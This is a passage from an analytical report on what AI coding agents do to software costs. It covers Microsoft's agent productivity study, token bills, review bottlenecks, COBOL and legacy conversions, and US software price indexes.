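1. They selected engineers who used either agent between 5 and 11 January and had merged at least two pull requests in a four-week period before the rollout. They left out the engineers with the highest and lowest output.
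2. They took a sample of engineers who never used either agent, split it at random into ten groups, and calculated each group's merged requests per engineer per day.
3. They fitted a statistical model to the 461 days before the rollout, to capture how the adopters' output had moved with that of the ten groups.
4. For the 115 days from 5 January to 29 April, they put the ten groups' actual output into the model to forecast the adopters' output without agents.
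5. They counted the gap between the forecast and the adopters' actual output as the effect of the agents.

For example, if adopters had always merged 1.25 times as many requests as the others, and the others merged 0.40 a day in March, the forecast for adopters would be 0.50. If they merged 0.62, the gain would be 24%. A company-wide holiday lowers both groups' output, so it does not distort the result.

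The estimated gain was 24.0%, with a 95% interval from 14.5% to 33.7%. It was 29.4% in February and 20.0% in March and April, a drop that chance could easily explain. An earlier gain among open-source projects that adopted the code editor Cursor faded within three months. Microsoft's gain lasted at least four months, but that is too short a period to detect a slow decline.

The 24% is close to the 27% that Cui and colleagues estimated for the first version of Copilot at the same company. Nobody has tested the two tools together, but if both estimates are right and the second gain came on top of the first, a Microsoft engineer who used both merged about 57% more than one without AI.

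### Light weeks and heavy weeks

In a second analysis, Murphy-Hill and colleagues compared each engineer's weeks with the same engineer's other weeks, which removes the effect of lasting differences between people, such as skill or role. They also adjusted for weeks that were unusual across the company.

| Comparison | Change in merged pull requests |
|---|---|
| First-week adopters against the forecast, January to April | +24.0% |
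| Weeks with three days of use against the same engineer's weeks with none | +15.0% |
| Weeks with five or more days of use against the same engineer's weeks with none | +50.1% |
| Weeks with any use, engineers who used only Copilot CLI | +24.9% |
| Weeks with any use, engineers who used only Claude Code | +11.4% |

A pattern like the 50% gain could appear even if agents did nothing, so it doesn't show what everyone could achieve by using agents daily. An engineer might merge one pull request on every day she writes code and always have the agent open when she does. She would record five days of use and five merged requests in a full week of coding, but only two of each in a week with three days of meetings. Her output would rise with her use of the agent, even though the agent had not made her any faster. Weeks of heavy use may also contain easier work, so Murphy-Hill and colleagues treat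 the result as an association rather than a causal effect.

The comparison by seniority has a similar problem. Junior engineers and senior managers appeared to gain more than mid-level engineers, whose output rose by 21% with three days of use a week. Staff in their first year gained a lot, but they would have improved anyway as they learned the job.

### How reliable the 24% is

As a placebo check, the researchers repeated the synthetic-control calculation as if the rollout had happened on 6 October 2025, before the adopters started using the agents. A sound method should find no effect at that date, and the estimate was −1.1%, with an interval from −10.6% to +8.6%. The adopters were therefore not already pulling ahead in the autumn.

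The check cannot detect a change that began in January. An engineer who started a big new project that month had a good reason both to try an agent and to merge more code. The comparison group may also be a poor one, because it includes only people who had never used an agent by the end of April. Someone who moved from coding to planning in February had little reason to try one, and people like that would lower the group's output, making the forecast for the adopters too low and the estimated gain too high. It is also unclear how far the result applies to engineers who did not try an agent in the first week, since the first to try a tool are often the ones who expect most from it.

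The number of merged pull requests also does not measure their value. Murphy-Hill and colleagues collected 609 survey responses from people who had attended an internal event on agents. One respondent had used Copilot CLI to split a huge test project into five files, a change the developer would never have attempted before. The change may be useful, but Microsoft would not have paid for it at the old cost, so it saves less than the count suggests. Another respondent said that coding tasks often took five to ten clarifying prompts, at 10 to 15 minutes a round, and that the waits left time to review other people's work. That engineer gained by doing two things at once. The study did not measure faults or added complexity.

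All three researchers work for Microsoft, which sells AI tools and owns GitHub, the maker of Copilot CLI. They disclose this and say it may have shaped their choices. The conflict of interest matters most in the comparison of the two tools, where Copilot CLI did more than twice as well as Claude Code, although public surveys had generally favoured Claude Code. The comparison is also a poor guide for other buyers because engineers may have used the tools for different kinds of work, and Microsoft had given Claude Code to particular divisions.

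It is fairly certain that merged requests rose, because the study had daily records for more than a year and its placebo check found no false effect. The records covered only Azure DevOps, one of the systems Microsoft's engineers use to share code, so they missed some requests. The size of the rise is less certain, and most of the likely errors would make the estimate too high.

### What the tokens cost

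If the agent is free, a 24% gain in output lowers the cost of each merged request by 19% under the unit-cost formula. But companies increasingly pay for agents by the token, and the bill can vary greatly between users. The table assumes a programmer who costs $150,000 a year and shows the change in unit cost at the middle and both ends of Microsoft's interval.

| Tokens per programmer per year | Output +14.5% | Output +24% | Output +33.7% |
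|---|---|---|---|
| Free | −13% | −19% | −25% |
| $7,500 (5% of cost) | −8% | −15% | −21% |
| $15,000 (10%) | −4% | −11% | −18% |
| $36,000 (24%) | +8% | 0 | −7% |
| $150,000 (100%) | +75% | +61% | +50% |

Murphy-Hill and colleagues say that a large organisation can spend millions of dollars a year on tokens, but they do not give Microsoft's bill. A bill of $10 million would be $500 for each of 20,000 engineers, which would hardly affect the result.

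Bills can grow much larger because an agent sends the model the record of the whole session so far at every step. If a session starts with 20,000 tokens of instructions and code and adds 2,000 at every step, the model processes 2.4 million tokens in 40 steps, which cost about $12 at $5 per million. In 80 steps it processes 7.9 million, which cost about $40, more than three times as much. An engineer who gives an agent four of these longer tasks every working day runs up about $36,000 a year, enough to cancel the 24% gain. Suppliers usually charge less for text that the model has already processed in the same session, so a real bill could be much lower.

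The most extreme reported figures come from Meta, where employees used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days and the heaviest user averaged 281 billion, according to a Fortune article quoted in the Microsoft study. At $5 per million tokens, the lowest price for Claude Opus 4.6, that person's use would have cost more than $1.4 million. Meta's staff were competing on a dashboard that ranked them by tokens used, so this is not normal use, but it shows what can happen when a company rewards the use of a tool instead of the work done with it.

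Shortly after the study period ended, Microsoft told engineers that most of them would lose their Claude Code licences in about a month and should move to Copilot CLI. Murphy-Hill and colleagues do not explain the decision. Cost is one possible reason. Another is that Microsoft owned Copilot CLI but had to buy Claude Code.

Gartner (2026), a research and advisory company, forecasts that AI coding costs will exceed the average developer's salary by 2028. It expects developers to use more tokens, suppliers to charge by use instead of per person, and model prices to rise. If tokens cost as much as the programmer, output would have to double to keep the unit cost the same, and Microsoft's gain was about a quarter of the increase required. Gartner sells advice on managing such costs. Its forecast could be wrong on prices, since the computing that compiled programs needed became cheaper every year.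 Companies can also limit their token use before the bill gets that high.

Gartner recommends several ways to do this, such as giving simple tasks to smaller models, setting limits on tokens, and sending the model only the information it needs. As an example of the last, splitting the 80-step task above into two sessions of 40 steps would cut its cost from $40 to $24, if the second session did not need the record of the first.

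### How much of the code AI writes

Many companies report the share of their code that AI writes. At Google, it rose from 25% of new code in October 2024 to 50% a year later and 75% in 2026, with engineers reviewing the result, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code* reports that the share at Snap is at least 65%. It also reports that Meta set a target for 65% of the engineers in some teams to use AI for more than three-quarters of their code in the first half of 2026.

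These shares are weak evidence about cost. A compiler produces nearly all the machine instructions in a COBOL program, but that doesn't show how fast the programmer works. Studies of output at individual companies have had very mixed results. Those that Murphy-Hill and colleagues reviewed range from no difference in the number of code changes saved, among 39 developers followed for two years, to a rise of more than 60% in merged requests.

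AI can write much of a company's code without a comparable increase in the pace of work. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, published in October 2026, concluded that there was "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of research at its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. Some parts of the research were becoming automated, but people remained involved. By then, AI was writing about three-quarters of new code across Google.

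By contrast, in an interview published on 29 November, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called the use of AI to build its successors a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both accounts can be true if AI now does a large part of the work but progress would have been about as fast without it, or if the effect grew after the report. The October report deserves more weight than a remark in an interview because it is based on an assessment of the whole research process.

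METR found more sign of a speed-up at Anthropic and tentatively credited AI with about 80% of it, Lorica reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR estimated that the pace at which AI models improve had doubled on well-defined tasks. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. It doesn't measure the cost of business software such as a billing system.

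### Review, testing and release

Microsoft counted only merged requests, so its reviewers must have handled the extra work, carefully or not. Other teams may have less time to spare. A team might write 50 requests a week and have time to review 55. If agents raised the number written to 62, the team could still merge only 55, so its output would rise by 10%, not 24%, and seven more requests would join the queue each week. After four months more than a hundred would be waiting, about two weeks' work. The team could then assign more people to reviewing, let requests wait or check them less carefully. The company that set its developers a target of doubling their output found that reviewers can become the limit well before the agents do.

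*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) provides the best evidence on what happens after the merge. It covers more than 100,000 GitHub developers and combines public records with Microsoft's data on who used which AI tool. The study matches each new user with a developer who had been about as active in the same week a year earlier, because many current "non-users" were probably using AI privately. The table shows the estimated effect of adopting autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. The last column shows what each count would imply for unit cost if the tools were free.

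| What is counted | Multiple of previous output | Implied change in unit cost |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 | −94% |
| Commits (saved code changes) | 2.8 | −64% |
| Pull requests | 2.5 | −60% |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 | −33% |
| Releases (versions made available to users) | 1.3 | −23% |

All these figures describe the same developers. A company that counted lines of code would conclude that software had become almost free, while one that counted releases would see a saving of less than a quarter, before the cost of tokens.

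Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before it with human effort. Their data fit an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for people's time. In a simplified version with one stage and equal weights:

output = [0.5 × code⁻³ + 0.5 × human effort⁻³]^(−1/3)

Code, human effort and output all start at 1. If code doubles and human effort stays the same, output rises by 21%. If code rises tenfold, output rises by 26%, and adding more code can't raise it further. Only more human effort, or tools that take over some of the checking, can raise that limit.

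Extra releases also do not always lead to more use. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new applications has risen overall since mid-2025 across four marketplaces, including Apple's App Store, but total use of new applications in their first three months has not. The new applications may be worse, or people may need longer to find them.

The study leaves out software that companies write for their own use, and its developers mostly worked on public projects and chose when to adopt the tools. Companies' internal software doesn't need an audience in an app store, but it does have to pass through review and release, so the gains would probably shrink there too. For agents that work alongside the developer, pull requests rose by 65% and releases by 20%, about three-tenths as much. If Microsoft's 24% shrank in the same proportion, finished software would rise by about 7%. Token spending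 of about $11,000 a year per programmer, rather than $36,000, would then be enough to cancel the saving.

Demirer told MIT Sloan that companies should look for the places where people spend too much time and see how AI can help there. An agent could summarise a change for reviewers, or run checks before they see it. Checks by the same agent that wrote the code are weaker, because it can build the same misunderstanding into both the program and its test, as with the refunds report.

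Some testing takes a fixed amount of time, however quickly the code is written. A company that changes its overtime rules may want to run the old and new payroll calculations side by side for two monthly pay runs before it relies on the new ones. An agent might cut the programming from a week to a day, but the company would still have to wait two months for the results.

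## Using AI to maintain and convert old business systems

AI has so far helped most with newer code. The company that told its developers to double their output saw almost no gain in its old systems. Yet maintenance accounts for roughly 45% to 67% of a system's lifetime cost on the estimates given earlier. PYMNTS's *2 Engineers, Unlimited Tokens and Cisco’s 98% Rewrite* (2026) reports that banks spend up to 85% of their IT budgets keeping decades-old systems running. AI could lower these costs by making old systems easier to change or cheap enough to replace.

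### Why old systems are hard to change

In many old systems, the code is the only complete record of the business rules. The people who wrote the specification have left, and later programmers changed the program without updating the document. Many of these systems also have few automated tests, so a programmer who changes one rule can't quickly check that the others still work. Ahmed and Galib (2026) warn in *AgentModernize* that conversions often lose unwritten rules and special cases, and that nobody notices until something fails in live use.

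Old systems also depend on each other. Google Cloud, which sells conversion services, points out that a single mainframe transaction can pass through millions of lines of code, and that overnight jobs have to run in a strict order. A billing job, for example, may have to wait for the payments job to finish. The organisation has to keep running while its programmers work, and a replacement may be unable to cope once it goes live, as happened at New Jersey's motor-vehicle division.

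Few programmers still know the older languages. According to 24matins' *OpenAI veut aider les banques à tourner la page du COBOL* (2026), OpenAI estimates that nearly 40% of banks rely on COBOL and claims that its models are now better at understanding and converting it.

Translating the code is only part of a conversion. IBM argues that the hard part is redesigning the data, replacing the software that runs the programs, and making sure that no transaction is lost or left half finished. IBM sells mainframes, so it has a reason to stress these difficulties, but federal managers told Fiorello and Cugini much the same in 1983.

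### Converting one COBOL program

Suppose a water company has a COBOL program that charges a fee on overdue bills. The heart of it is three lines:

```
COMPUTE LATE-FEE = BALANCE * 0.015.
IF REGION = 7 AND BILL-MONTH = 12
    MOVE 0 TO LATE-FEE.
```

An AI-assisted conversion to Java might go like this:

1. **Reading the code.** An agent lists the files the program reads and writes, the overnight job that runs it, and the other programs that use its results. It also looks for code that never runs. HCLTech's *From COBOL to Modern Java*, a supplier's account, puts such dead code at up to 25% of a large collection of COBOL programs.
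2. **Recovering the rules.** The agent writes the rules in plain English. The fee is 1.5% of the balance, any fraction of a cent is dropped, and customers in region 7 pay no fee in December. Nobody remembers why region 7 is exempt, so someone in the billing department has to find out whether the company still owes those customers the exemption.
3. **Translating.** The agent writes Java from the agreed rules. Some suppliers use a conventional converter for this step, which handles every statement in the same way, and use AI to support it. GFT's *Modernizing Core Banking with Generative AI* (2026) describes this approach at an international bank.
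4. **Testing against old outputs.** The company runs both programs on the same bills and compares the results line by line. On a balance of $125.70, the exact fee is $1.8855. COBOL drops the extra digits unless told to round, so the old program charges $1.88. A Java version that rounds charges $1.89. Over a million overdue bills, the difference comes to about $5,000, and the totals no longer match the accounts.
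5. **Switching over.** The two programs run side by side for a few billing cycles while staff investigate every difference. The company then moves one region at a time to the new program and keeps the old one ready in case of trouble.

Old outputs are a good test only if they cover every rule. If the company tests with June's bills, the December exemption never applies, and a translation that leaves it out passes. Testing a full year of bills would catch the omission. Rules that depend on rarer events need a different check, which researchers are still developing. *IRONPROOF* (2026) describes a system that translates COBOL into Python and uses a mathematical solver to check that the two versions are equivalent, though the paper's author has a financial interest in the system.

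Ahmed and Galib separate steps 2 and 3 for a similar reason. In their method, four agents extract the rules, write the specification, generate the code and validate it, so people can inspect the rules before any new code exists.

### What an agent leaves out

In *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents*, Alves, Politowski and Montandon (2026) measured how much of an old system a coding agent preserves when nobody corrects it. The system manages shopping centres, has been in use for more than twenty years, and was written in Visual Basic 6, which Microsoft has abandoned. Alves, who maintains it, chose twelve features with about 36,000 lines of code and listed by hand all 331 rules and database operations in them. He then gave Claude Code a single instruction per feature to rewrite it in C#, and compared the old and new versions.

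| Complexity of the feature | Features | Rules and operations reproduced | Average token cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 6 | 92% | $1.66 |
| Medium | 4 | 81% | $4.97 |
| High | 2 | 47% | $10.23 |
| All | 12 | 70% | $4.19 |

The whole job took 59 minutes and cost $50.29. A second engineer checked the 160 business rules independently and agreed with Alves on 93% of them.

Of the 100 rules and operations that failed, the agent had written six badly and left out the other 94, even though it had the old code for them. It did well where the old programmers had gathered the rules in one place and poorly where they had scattered them behind buttons and form fields, as Visual Basic encouraged. In the purchasing feature, for example, the old system emailed a manager to approve a request and held it until the manager acted. The new version saved the request and sent no email.

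Omissions like this are hard to find because the new program runs without an error. Alves could count them only because he had already listed the rules, and most companies have no such list. Checking therefore accounts for most of the cost of the conversion. If finding and adding each missing item took an engineer two hours at $75 an hour, the repairs would cost $15,000, about 300 times the token bill.

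The trial is a hard test because the agent got no feedback between attempts. Alves and colleagues cite earlier work in which rounds of human correction made translated code much more faithful to the original. A company would also normally let the agent try again after a failed comparison.

### One developer and four agents

*One Developer Is All You Need* (Vilas Boas, Pinto and colleagues, 2026) reports that one engineer using AI at Itaú Unibanco, a large Brazilian bank, delivered a project planned for a team of four. The project was a service that lets people without an account sign documents digitally, and it had to connect to the bank's older systems and comply with banking rules.

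The engineer directed AI agents in four roles. The first turned business needs into requirements, and the second read all nine of the project's code repositories and drafted detailed specifications. The third wrote the business rules and screens while the engineer reviewed each piece. The fourth built routine parts, such as infrastructure and connections between systems, on its own. The engineer finished five features in nine weeks, in August and September 2025.

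| | Four engineers, as planned | One engineer with agents |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | 18 weeks | 9 weeks |
| Labour | 72 person-weeks | 9 person-weeks |
| Staff cost | R$492,000 | R$60,000 |
| AI tools | not given | R$5,000 to R$7,000 |

Compared with the plan, labour fell to an eighth. A plan is a weak baseline, but the bank also had a record of the team's earlier work. Four engineers had usually finished four or five features in twelve weeks, or 10 to 12 person-weeks per feature. The single engineer needed 1.8 person-weeks per feature, which is still a five- to sevenfold gain if the features were of similar size.

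Vilas Boas and colleagues also report that the effort per unit of complexity fell from 8.93 hours to 2.2, which they call a 51% reduction. That would be a 75% reduction, and the 2.2 hours can't be right either. The project scored 890 units, so at 2.2 hours each it would have taken nearly 2,000 hours, about five times what one person works in nine weeks. Elsewhere they give 2.2 as the number of units completed per hour, so they probably mixed up the two measures.

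Reviewers accepted 90% of the AI-written code without structural changes, and the only fault found after validation was an accessibility bug. All 113 integration tests passed, but this is limited evidence of quality because the bank's release system blocks any feature that fails one. The agents also wrote those tests themselves, from the same specifications as the code.

This is one project, and its engineer was one of the researchers. The engineer had worked at the bank for four years and knew its systems well enough to catch the agents' mistakes. Undocumented connections to older systems were the most frequent cause of rework. Each piece of work still took 15 to 20 days from start to release, because approvals and accessibility checks went no faster.

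A project that depends on one person also stalls if that person leaves. Vilas Boas and colleagues recommend two engineers and a part-time product specialist instead, though they have not tested this. Without the specialist and the tools, two engineers working the same nine weeks would cost R$120,000, about a quarter of the cost of the original plan.

### Google's and Amazon's migrations

Google and Amazon have used AI on a much larger scale, for narrower changes that they had to repeat thousands of times. Google's advertising systems, for example, stored many customer and campaign ID numbers in a format that can't go above about 2.1 billion, and they were running out of new ones. Developers had to find every place in the code that handled such a number and switch it to a larger format.

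*Migrating Code At Scale With LLMs At Google* (Ziftci, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes how three developers did this for 39 kinds of number in a year. Every night, a program searched for places that might need changing and asked an AI model to edit them. The program threw out any edit that only changed spacing, failed to compile or broke an existing test. The developers checked the remaining edits and sent them to the teams that owned the code. The model wrote the first version of 74% of the 595 changes, and developers then corrected about half of those.

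The developers estimated that the system halved the time they needed, but nobody timed the work, and the same developers had helped design the system. An earlier migration of a single number by hand had taken about two years, but migrations vary too much in size for a direct comparison. One of the 39 migrations touched a single file, and another touched 418. The estimate also doesn't show how much time the 306 reviewers spent.

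Forecasts make a poor baseline here too. Nikolov, Codecasa and colleagues (2025) write in *How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?* that Google had expected the full job to take hundreds of engineer-years by hand. Even half of that is far more work than three people can do in a year, so the forecast was much too high unless the 39 numbers were a small part of the job.

In another Google project, engineers used AI to move 5,359 test files to a newer testing library in three months, and they kept about 87% of the AI's code unchanged. Reviewing was the slowest step, so the team limited how many changes it sent out each week. Nikolov and colleagues do not know whether the AI's changes will affect code quality in the long run.

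Amazon reported a much larger saving. In August 2024 its chief executive, Andy Jassy, said AI had cut the average time to upgrade an application to a newer version of the Java language from 50 developer-days to a few hours, and had saved 4,500 developer-years. Developers had accepted 79% of the AI's changes unchanged, according to his statement, which the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog.

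The 4,500 years is an estimate. AWS, the Amazon cloud division that sells the tool, explains in *Amazon Q Developer just reached a $260 million dollar milestone* that it counted the outside components it had upgraded and assumed that each would have taken a developer a day or more. Jassy's two figures are consistent with each other. At 250 working days a year, 4,500 years would cover 22,500 upgrades of 50 days each, and Amazon says it upgraded tens of thousands of applications. But both figures may rest on the same assumption, so neither confirms the other. The $260 million a year in the title comes from needing fewer servers, because the newer Java runs faster. Upgrading by hand would have saved the same amount, but later.

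Both companies had advantages that a water company with an old COBOL system lacks. They were making small, well-defined changes within the same language, and they had many automated tests to catch mistakes.

### COBOL conversions at banks

For COBOL itself, the published figures come mostly from suppliers. The bank Itaú has been moving its systems off older computers since 2018. In October 2026, Itaú and its supplier GFT announced that AI agents had cut the time needed to move overnight jobs from the mainframe to the cloud by up to 70%, which is the best result rather than the average. IT Finanzmagazin's *GFT und Itaú Unibanco* (2026) pointed out that the two companies did not disclose how long the work had taken before or how many jobs they had moved.

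AWS's *Learnings from COBOL modernization in the real world* reports that the payments company Fiserv finished a mainframe project in 17 months that would otherwise have taken at least 29, a saving of 41%. The 29-month baseline is again a forecast. If translation is 30% of such a project, speeding it up could save at most 30%, so AI would have to speed up other steps as well. Testing is probably one of them, since AWS reports that the car maker BMW cut testing time by 75% during its own conversion while increasing the share of code that its tests covered.

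In November 2026, the network equipment maker Cisco announced a plan to replace nearly all its old code within two years, with an unlimited AI budget. No results exist yet.

Models trained specially for COBOL may help. *COBOL-Coder* (2026) found that one such model did much better than general-purpose models at writing COBOL and translating it to and from Java. Experienced COBOL developers who tried the model thought it useful for conversions, but still wanted people to check the results and supply knowledge of the wider system.

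### Whether AI-written code costs more to keep

A converted system, like a new one, has to be maintained for years. If AI-written code is harder to maintain, the saving on building it will shrink. In *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, He, Miller and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of this in 806 open-source GitHub projects that had adopted Cursor, the AI code editor, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025. They identified these projects by a settings file that Cursor users can add. To estimate what would have happened without Cursor, they compared them with 1,380 similar projects that lacked the file.

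A scanning program called SonarQube counted warnings, which mark possible faults and security holes, and scored how hard the code was to follow.

| Measure | Average change after adoption | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Saved code changes | +3% (could be chance) | first two months |
| Lines added | +29% | first two months |
| Warnings | +30% | throughout |
| Complexity | +42% | throughout |

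In the first month, projects added three to five times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have. After two months, output was back to normal, but the extra warnings and complexity remained.

Much of the increase in warnings and complexity reflects bigger projects, because both are totals for all the code. When He and colleagues allowed for growth in size, Cursor projects had no more warnings than others. Complexity was still 9% higher, which suggests that code written with Cursor was somewhat harder to follow.

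Complex code slows later work, but not enough to explain why the initial gain faded. By the study's estimates, a 42% rise in complexity would cut the number of lines a project adds the next month by about 22%, far less than the initial jump. He et al. think that many developers also got frustrated with the tool and stopped using it. Their data partly support this, since projects whose developers kept updating the Cursor settings still showed a gain.

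The results may not carry over to business software. The typical project had three contributors, who could drop a tool whenever they liked, and the models were much weaker than those of late 2026. At Microsoft, where engineers worked under managers and reviewed each other's code, the 24% gain from agents lasted throughout the four-month study. He and colleagues also measured warnings rather than faults that users ran into.

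If a system costs 100 to build and 81 to maintain, a 20% cut in the building cost from AI would save 20. Maintenance costs could then rise by about 25% before they cancelled that saving. If they rose by 9%, in line with complexity, they would add about 7, and the lifetime saving would fall to about 13.

Direct evidence on faults is thin and mixed. Faros AI found that AI use was correlated with more bugs, while the *Echoes of AI* trial found that code written with AI was about as quick to change as code written without it. Vukovic and colleagues reviewed 35 surveys of AI coding assistants and found that most were short-term and only four covered quality assurance.

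### Tests, documentation and reading old code

AI can also make old systems cheaper to maintain. Besides the 113 integration tests, the agents at Itaú wrote most of the 65 tests that checked whole tasks from the user's side, and the engineer reviewed them and filled the gaps. Automated tests covered more than 90% of the code. Google used AI to delete code left over from finished experiments, so there was less code to maintain. The AI handled the main code well but had trouble with tests that covered several experiments at once.

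AI may save maintenance programmers the most time on reading code. In the Hewlett-Packard estimate, understanding existing programs accounted for 27% of a system's lifetime cost. If AI halved the time this takes, total cost would fall by 13.5%, nearly as much as the 15% saved by doubling coding speed when coding is 30% of the work. Developers in Vukovic's own survey said that AI helped them find relevant information and document their code for others, but nobody measured how much time it saved them.

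The specifications that agents work from can also be useful later. The team at Itaú thought theirs were detailed enough for another engineer to take over the project halfway through. Ahmed and Galib think regulated companies can use the list of recovered rules to show an auditor what the new system is supposed to do. But someone has to update these documents whenever the rules change, which the owners of many COBOL systems neglected to do.

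## What buyers pay: price indexes and outsourcing contracts

Most of the evidence so far concerns what software costs to make. When that cost falls, buyers save money only if suppliers pass on some of the saving. US price indexes cover the whole market but mix observed prices with assumptions. Outsourcing contracts show what individual clients negotiate, and clients of India's large suppliers negotiated hard in 2025 and 2026.

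### How US statisticians price software

The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles US GDP, keeps a price index for each of the three kinds of business software. BEA's *Private Fixed Investment* (2019) describes the methods.

For packaged software, BEA starts from prices that the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) collects from publishers. When a new version costs the same as the old one but does more, as often happens, BLS asks the publisher what the new features cost to develop and how many licences of the previous version it sold (Fleming 2024, *Enterprise Information and Communications Technology Software Pricing and Developer Productivity Measurement*). Suppose a payroll package stays at $500, the new features cost $2 million to develop, and the publisher sold 100,000 licences of the previous version. The features cost $20 per licence, so BLS records a 4% fall in price.

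BEA then subtracts about 3.2 more percentage points a year, because older studies found that packaged software prices fell faster than the BLS figures showed. Those studies mostly covered programs for personal computers. Byrne and Corrado (2017), in *ICT Asset Prices*, found no such studies of the software that runs large organisations.

Custom software is harder to price because nobody buys the same system twice. BEA takes a weighted average of the packaged index and an index of production costs, mainly the pay of programmers and systems analysts. It also uses this average for own-account software, which has no price.

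The main objection is that pay measures the cost of an hour of programming, regardless of how much the programmer gets done. BEA did not correct the cost index for this until 2018, when it added a productivity adjustment going back to 1997. Strassner and Wasshausen's *BEA Deflators for Information & Communications Tech. Goods & Services* puts the adjustment at about 1.5 points a year up to 2006 and 0.8 points afterwards. It describes the later figure as a "judgmental combination" of two measures, one of which covers the whole private economy outside farming.

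An adjustment of that kind cannot reflect a sudden change in programming. Suppose that in one year programmers' pay rises 4%, packaged prices fall 2%, and BEA assumes that productivity grows by 1%. With equal weights on productivity-adjusted pay and packaged prices, the custom index rises 0.5%. If an AI tool had raised output per programmer by 26% that year, the pay cost of each unit of software would have fallen by 17%, but the index would still have risen 0.5%.

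### An index based on real projects

BEA has tried to do better. It paid for Q/P Management Group's *Price Indexes for Custom and Own-Account Software* (2006), which used records of about 5,500 custom and in-house projects from 1993 to 2003, sized in function points. The answer depended almost entirely on the method:

| Method | Change in price per year |
|---|---|
| Average price per project | +26% |
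| Average price per function point | +13% |
| Similar projects compared year by year | +19% to +22% |
| One regression for all years | +5% to +12% |
| A separate regression for each pair of years | −4% to −19% |

The regressions predict a project's price from its size, type, industry and other features, and count the remaining difference between years as the price change. They hold output per hour constant, so they would leave out a price cut that came from a faster tool. The mix of clients changed from banks and insurers in the 1990s to telephone companies after 2000, and that shift is hard to separate from a change in prices.

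Output per hour in these records fell by about 8% a year, which Q/P Management Group blamed on stricter quality procedures and the move to outsourcing. The ISBSG's project records also showed no rise in output over time, so neither collection shows an overall productivity gain from the tools of the 1990s. BEA later worked on an index of this kind, using thousands of projects and dozens of statistical models, but Strassner and Wasshausen report that the results were "too volatile to trust".

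### What the indexes show

The custom software index in BEA's *Price Index for Private Fixed Investment in Intellectual Property Products* fell from 100 in 2017 to 88.6 in 2024, or about 1.7% a year. The table compares it with BEA's packaged software index and with estimates from a Federal Reserve staff paper by Byrne and Corrado.

| Average change per year | Packaged | Custom |
|---|---|---|
| BEA, 1985–2017 | −6.1% | −0.3% |
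| BEA, 2017–2021 | −2.1% | −2.6% |
| BEA, 2021–2024 | −0.2% | −0.5% |
| Byrne and Corrado, 1987–2004 | −9.0% | −2.0% |
| Byrne and Corrado, 2004–2015 | −7.0% | −2.2% |

Over the long run, packaged software prices fell several times faster than custom software prices. Custom prices hardly changed between 1985 and 2017, a period that covers the rise of CASE, RAD and visual builders. General consumer prices more than doubled in those years, so custom software became cheaper relative to other goods and services.

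The gap between Byrne and Corrado's price indexes for custom and packaged software comes partly from an assumption. They followed BEA in treating custom programming as half as productive as packaged, so their custom index is an average of the packaged index and a cost index. The custom index could have fallen as fast as the packaged index only if the cost index had fallen just as fast.

The recent fall in BEA's custom index also depends heavily on assumptions. Since 2017 it has fallen by 1.7% a year and the packaged index by 1.3%. The custom index averages the packaged index with a cost part, so the cost part must have fallen by more than 1.7% a year. Programmers' pay almost certainly rose, so BEA must have assumed productivity growth well above 0.8 points, or changed its method. The index is therefore poor evidence about AI, though it fell more slowly after coding assistants arrived than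 before.

The newest figures cover all business software together. In BEA's *Private fixed investment, chained price index*, software prices fell 2.0% in 2025 after rising 0.7% in 2024. The quarterly changes in BEA's *Gross Private Domestic Investment* are erratic. At annual rates, prices fell 12.0% in the second quarter of 2025, rose 7.1% in the third, and fell 11.7% in the first quarter of 2026. Over the five quarters to March 2026, they fell a total of about 5.6%. That could be the start of a faster decline, but prices rose in two of the five quarters. All these figures predate the annual update that BEA (2026) announced in August, which may have revised them.

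Fleming thinks the official index greatly understates the fall in software prices. He estimated that they fell 6.4% a year from 2015 to 2021, compared with 2.0% in the index. His estimate is broader, covering the cost of everything a company's computing department uses to produce software, including cloud services, open-source code and hardware, so cheaper computing accounts for some of the difference. It also ends before AI assistants went on sale.

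### One cost, many buyers

Packaged software fell so much in price mostly because more buyers came to share each product's development cost. Suppose a payroll package costs $50 million to develop, however many customers buy it, and each customer costs another $200 to serve:

| | Customers | Cost per customer |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5,000 | $10,200 |
| Programmers work twice as fast | 5,000 | $5,200 |
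| Ten times as many customers | 50,000 | $1,200 |

With ten times as many customers, the cost falls by 88%, almost exactly as much as BEA's packaged index fell between 1985 and 2017. The match is a coincidence, but a growing market can explain a fall of that size without any gain in output per programmer. Programmers of custom and packaged software had much the same languages and tools, so better tools cannot account for most of the gap.

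Packaged software prices have fallen little since 2017, probably in part because a market cannot grow tenfold again once most companies already have a payroll package. Even that small fall depends on BEA's adjustment of 3.2 points a year. Without it, the packaged index would have risen by about 1.9% a year from 2017 to 2024.

### Replacing a package with your own software

If AI makes programming cheap enough, companies might write their own software instead of buying packages. Software companies around the world have lost market value on fears that AI will make parts of their business obsolete, according to *AI Reshapes India's IT Services Sector Contracts*, a Reuters story in the Deccan Chronicle.

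Vendors spread development costs over many customers, which makes it harder for a company to save money by building its own software. Suppose a company pays $40,000 a year for a package but uses only a tenth of it, and that tenth would cost $2 million to write by hand. At Itaú, one engineer with AI agents needed an eighth of the planned labour, the strongest result in any of the cases here. At that rate the company could build its own version for $250,000. Maintenance, at Shape of Code's ratio, would add about $200,000 over the system's life. The total is still more than ten years of licence fees, which come to $400,000. If the company uses only a hundredth of the package, its own version would cost $45,000 including maintenance, which it would recover in just over a year. Building should therefore spread first among small tools, such as the academic's swimming log, and last among large systems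 that have to keep up with tax law.

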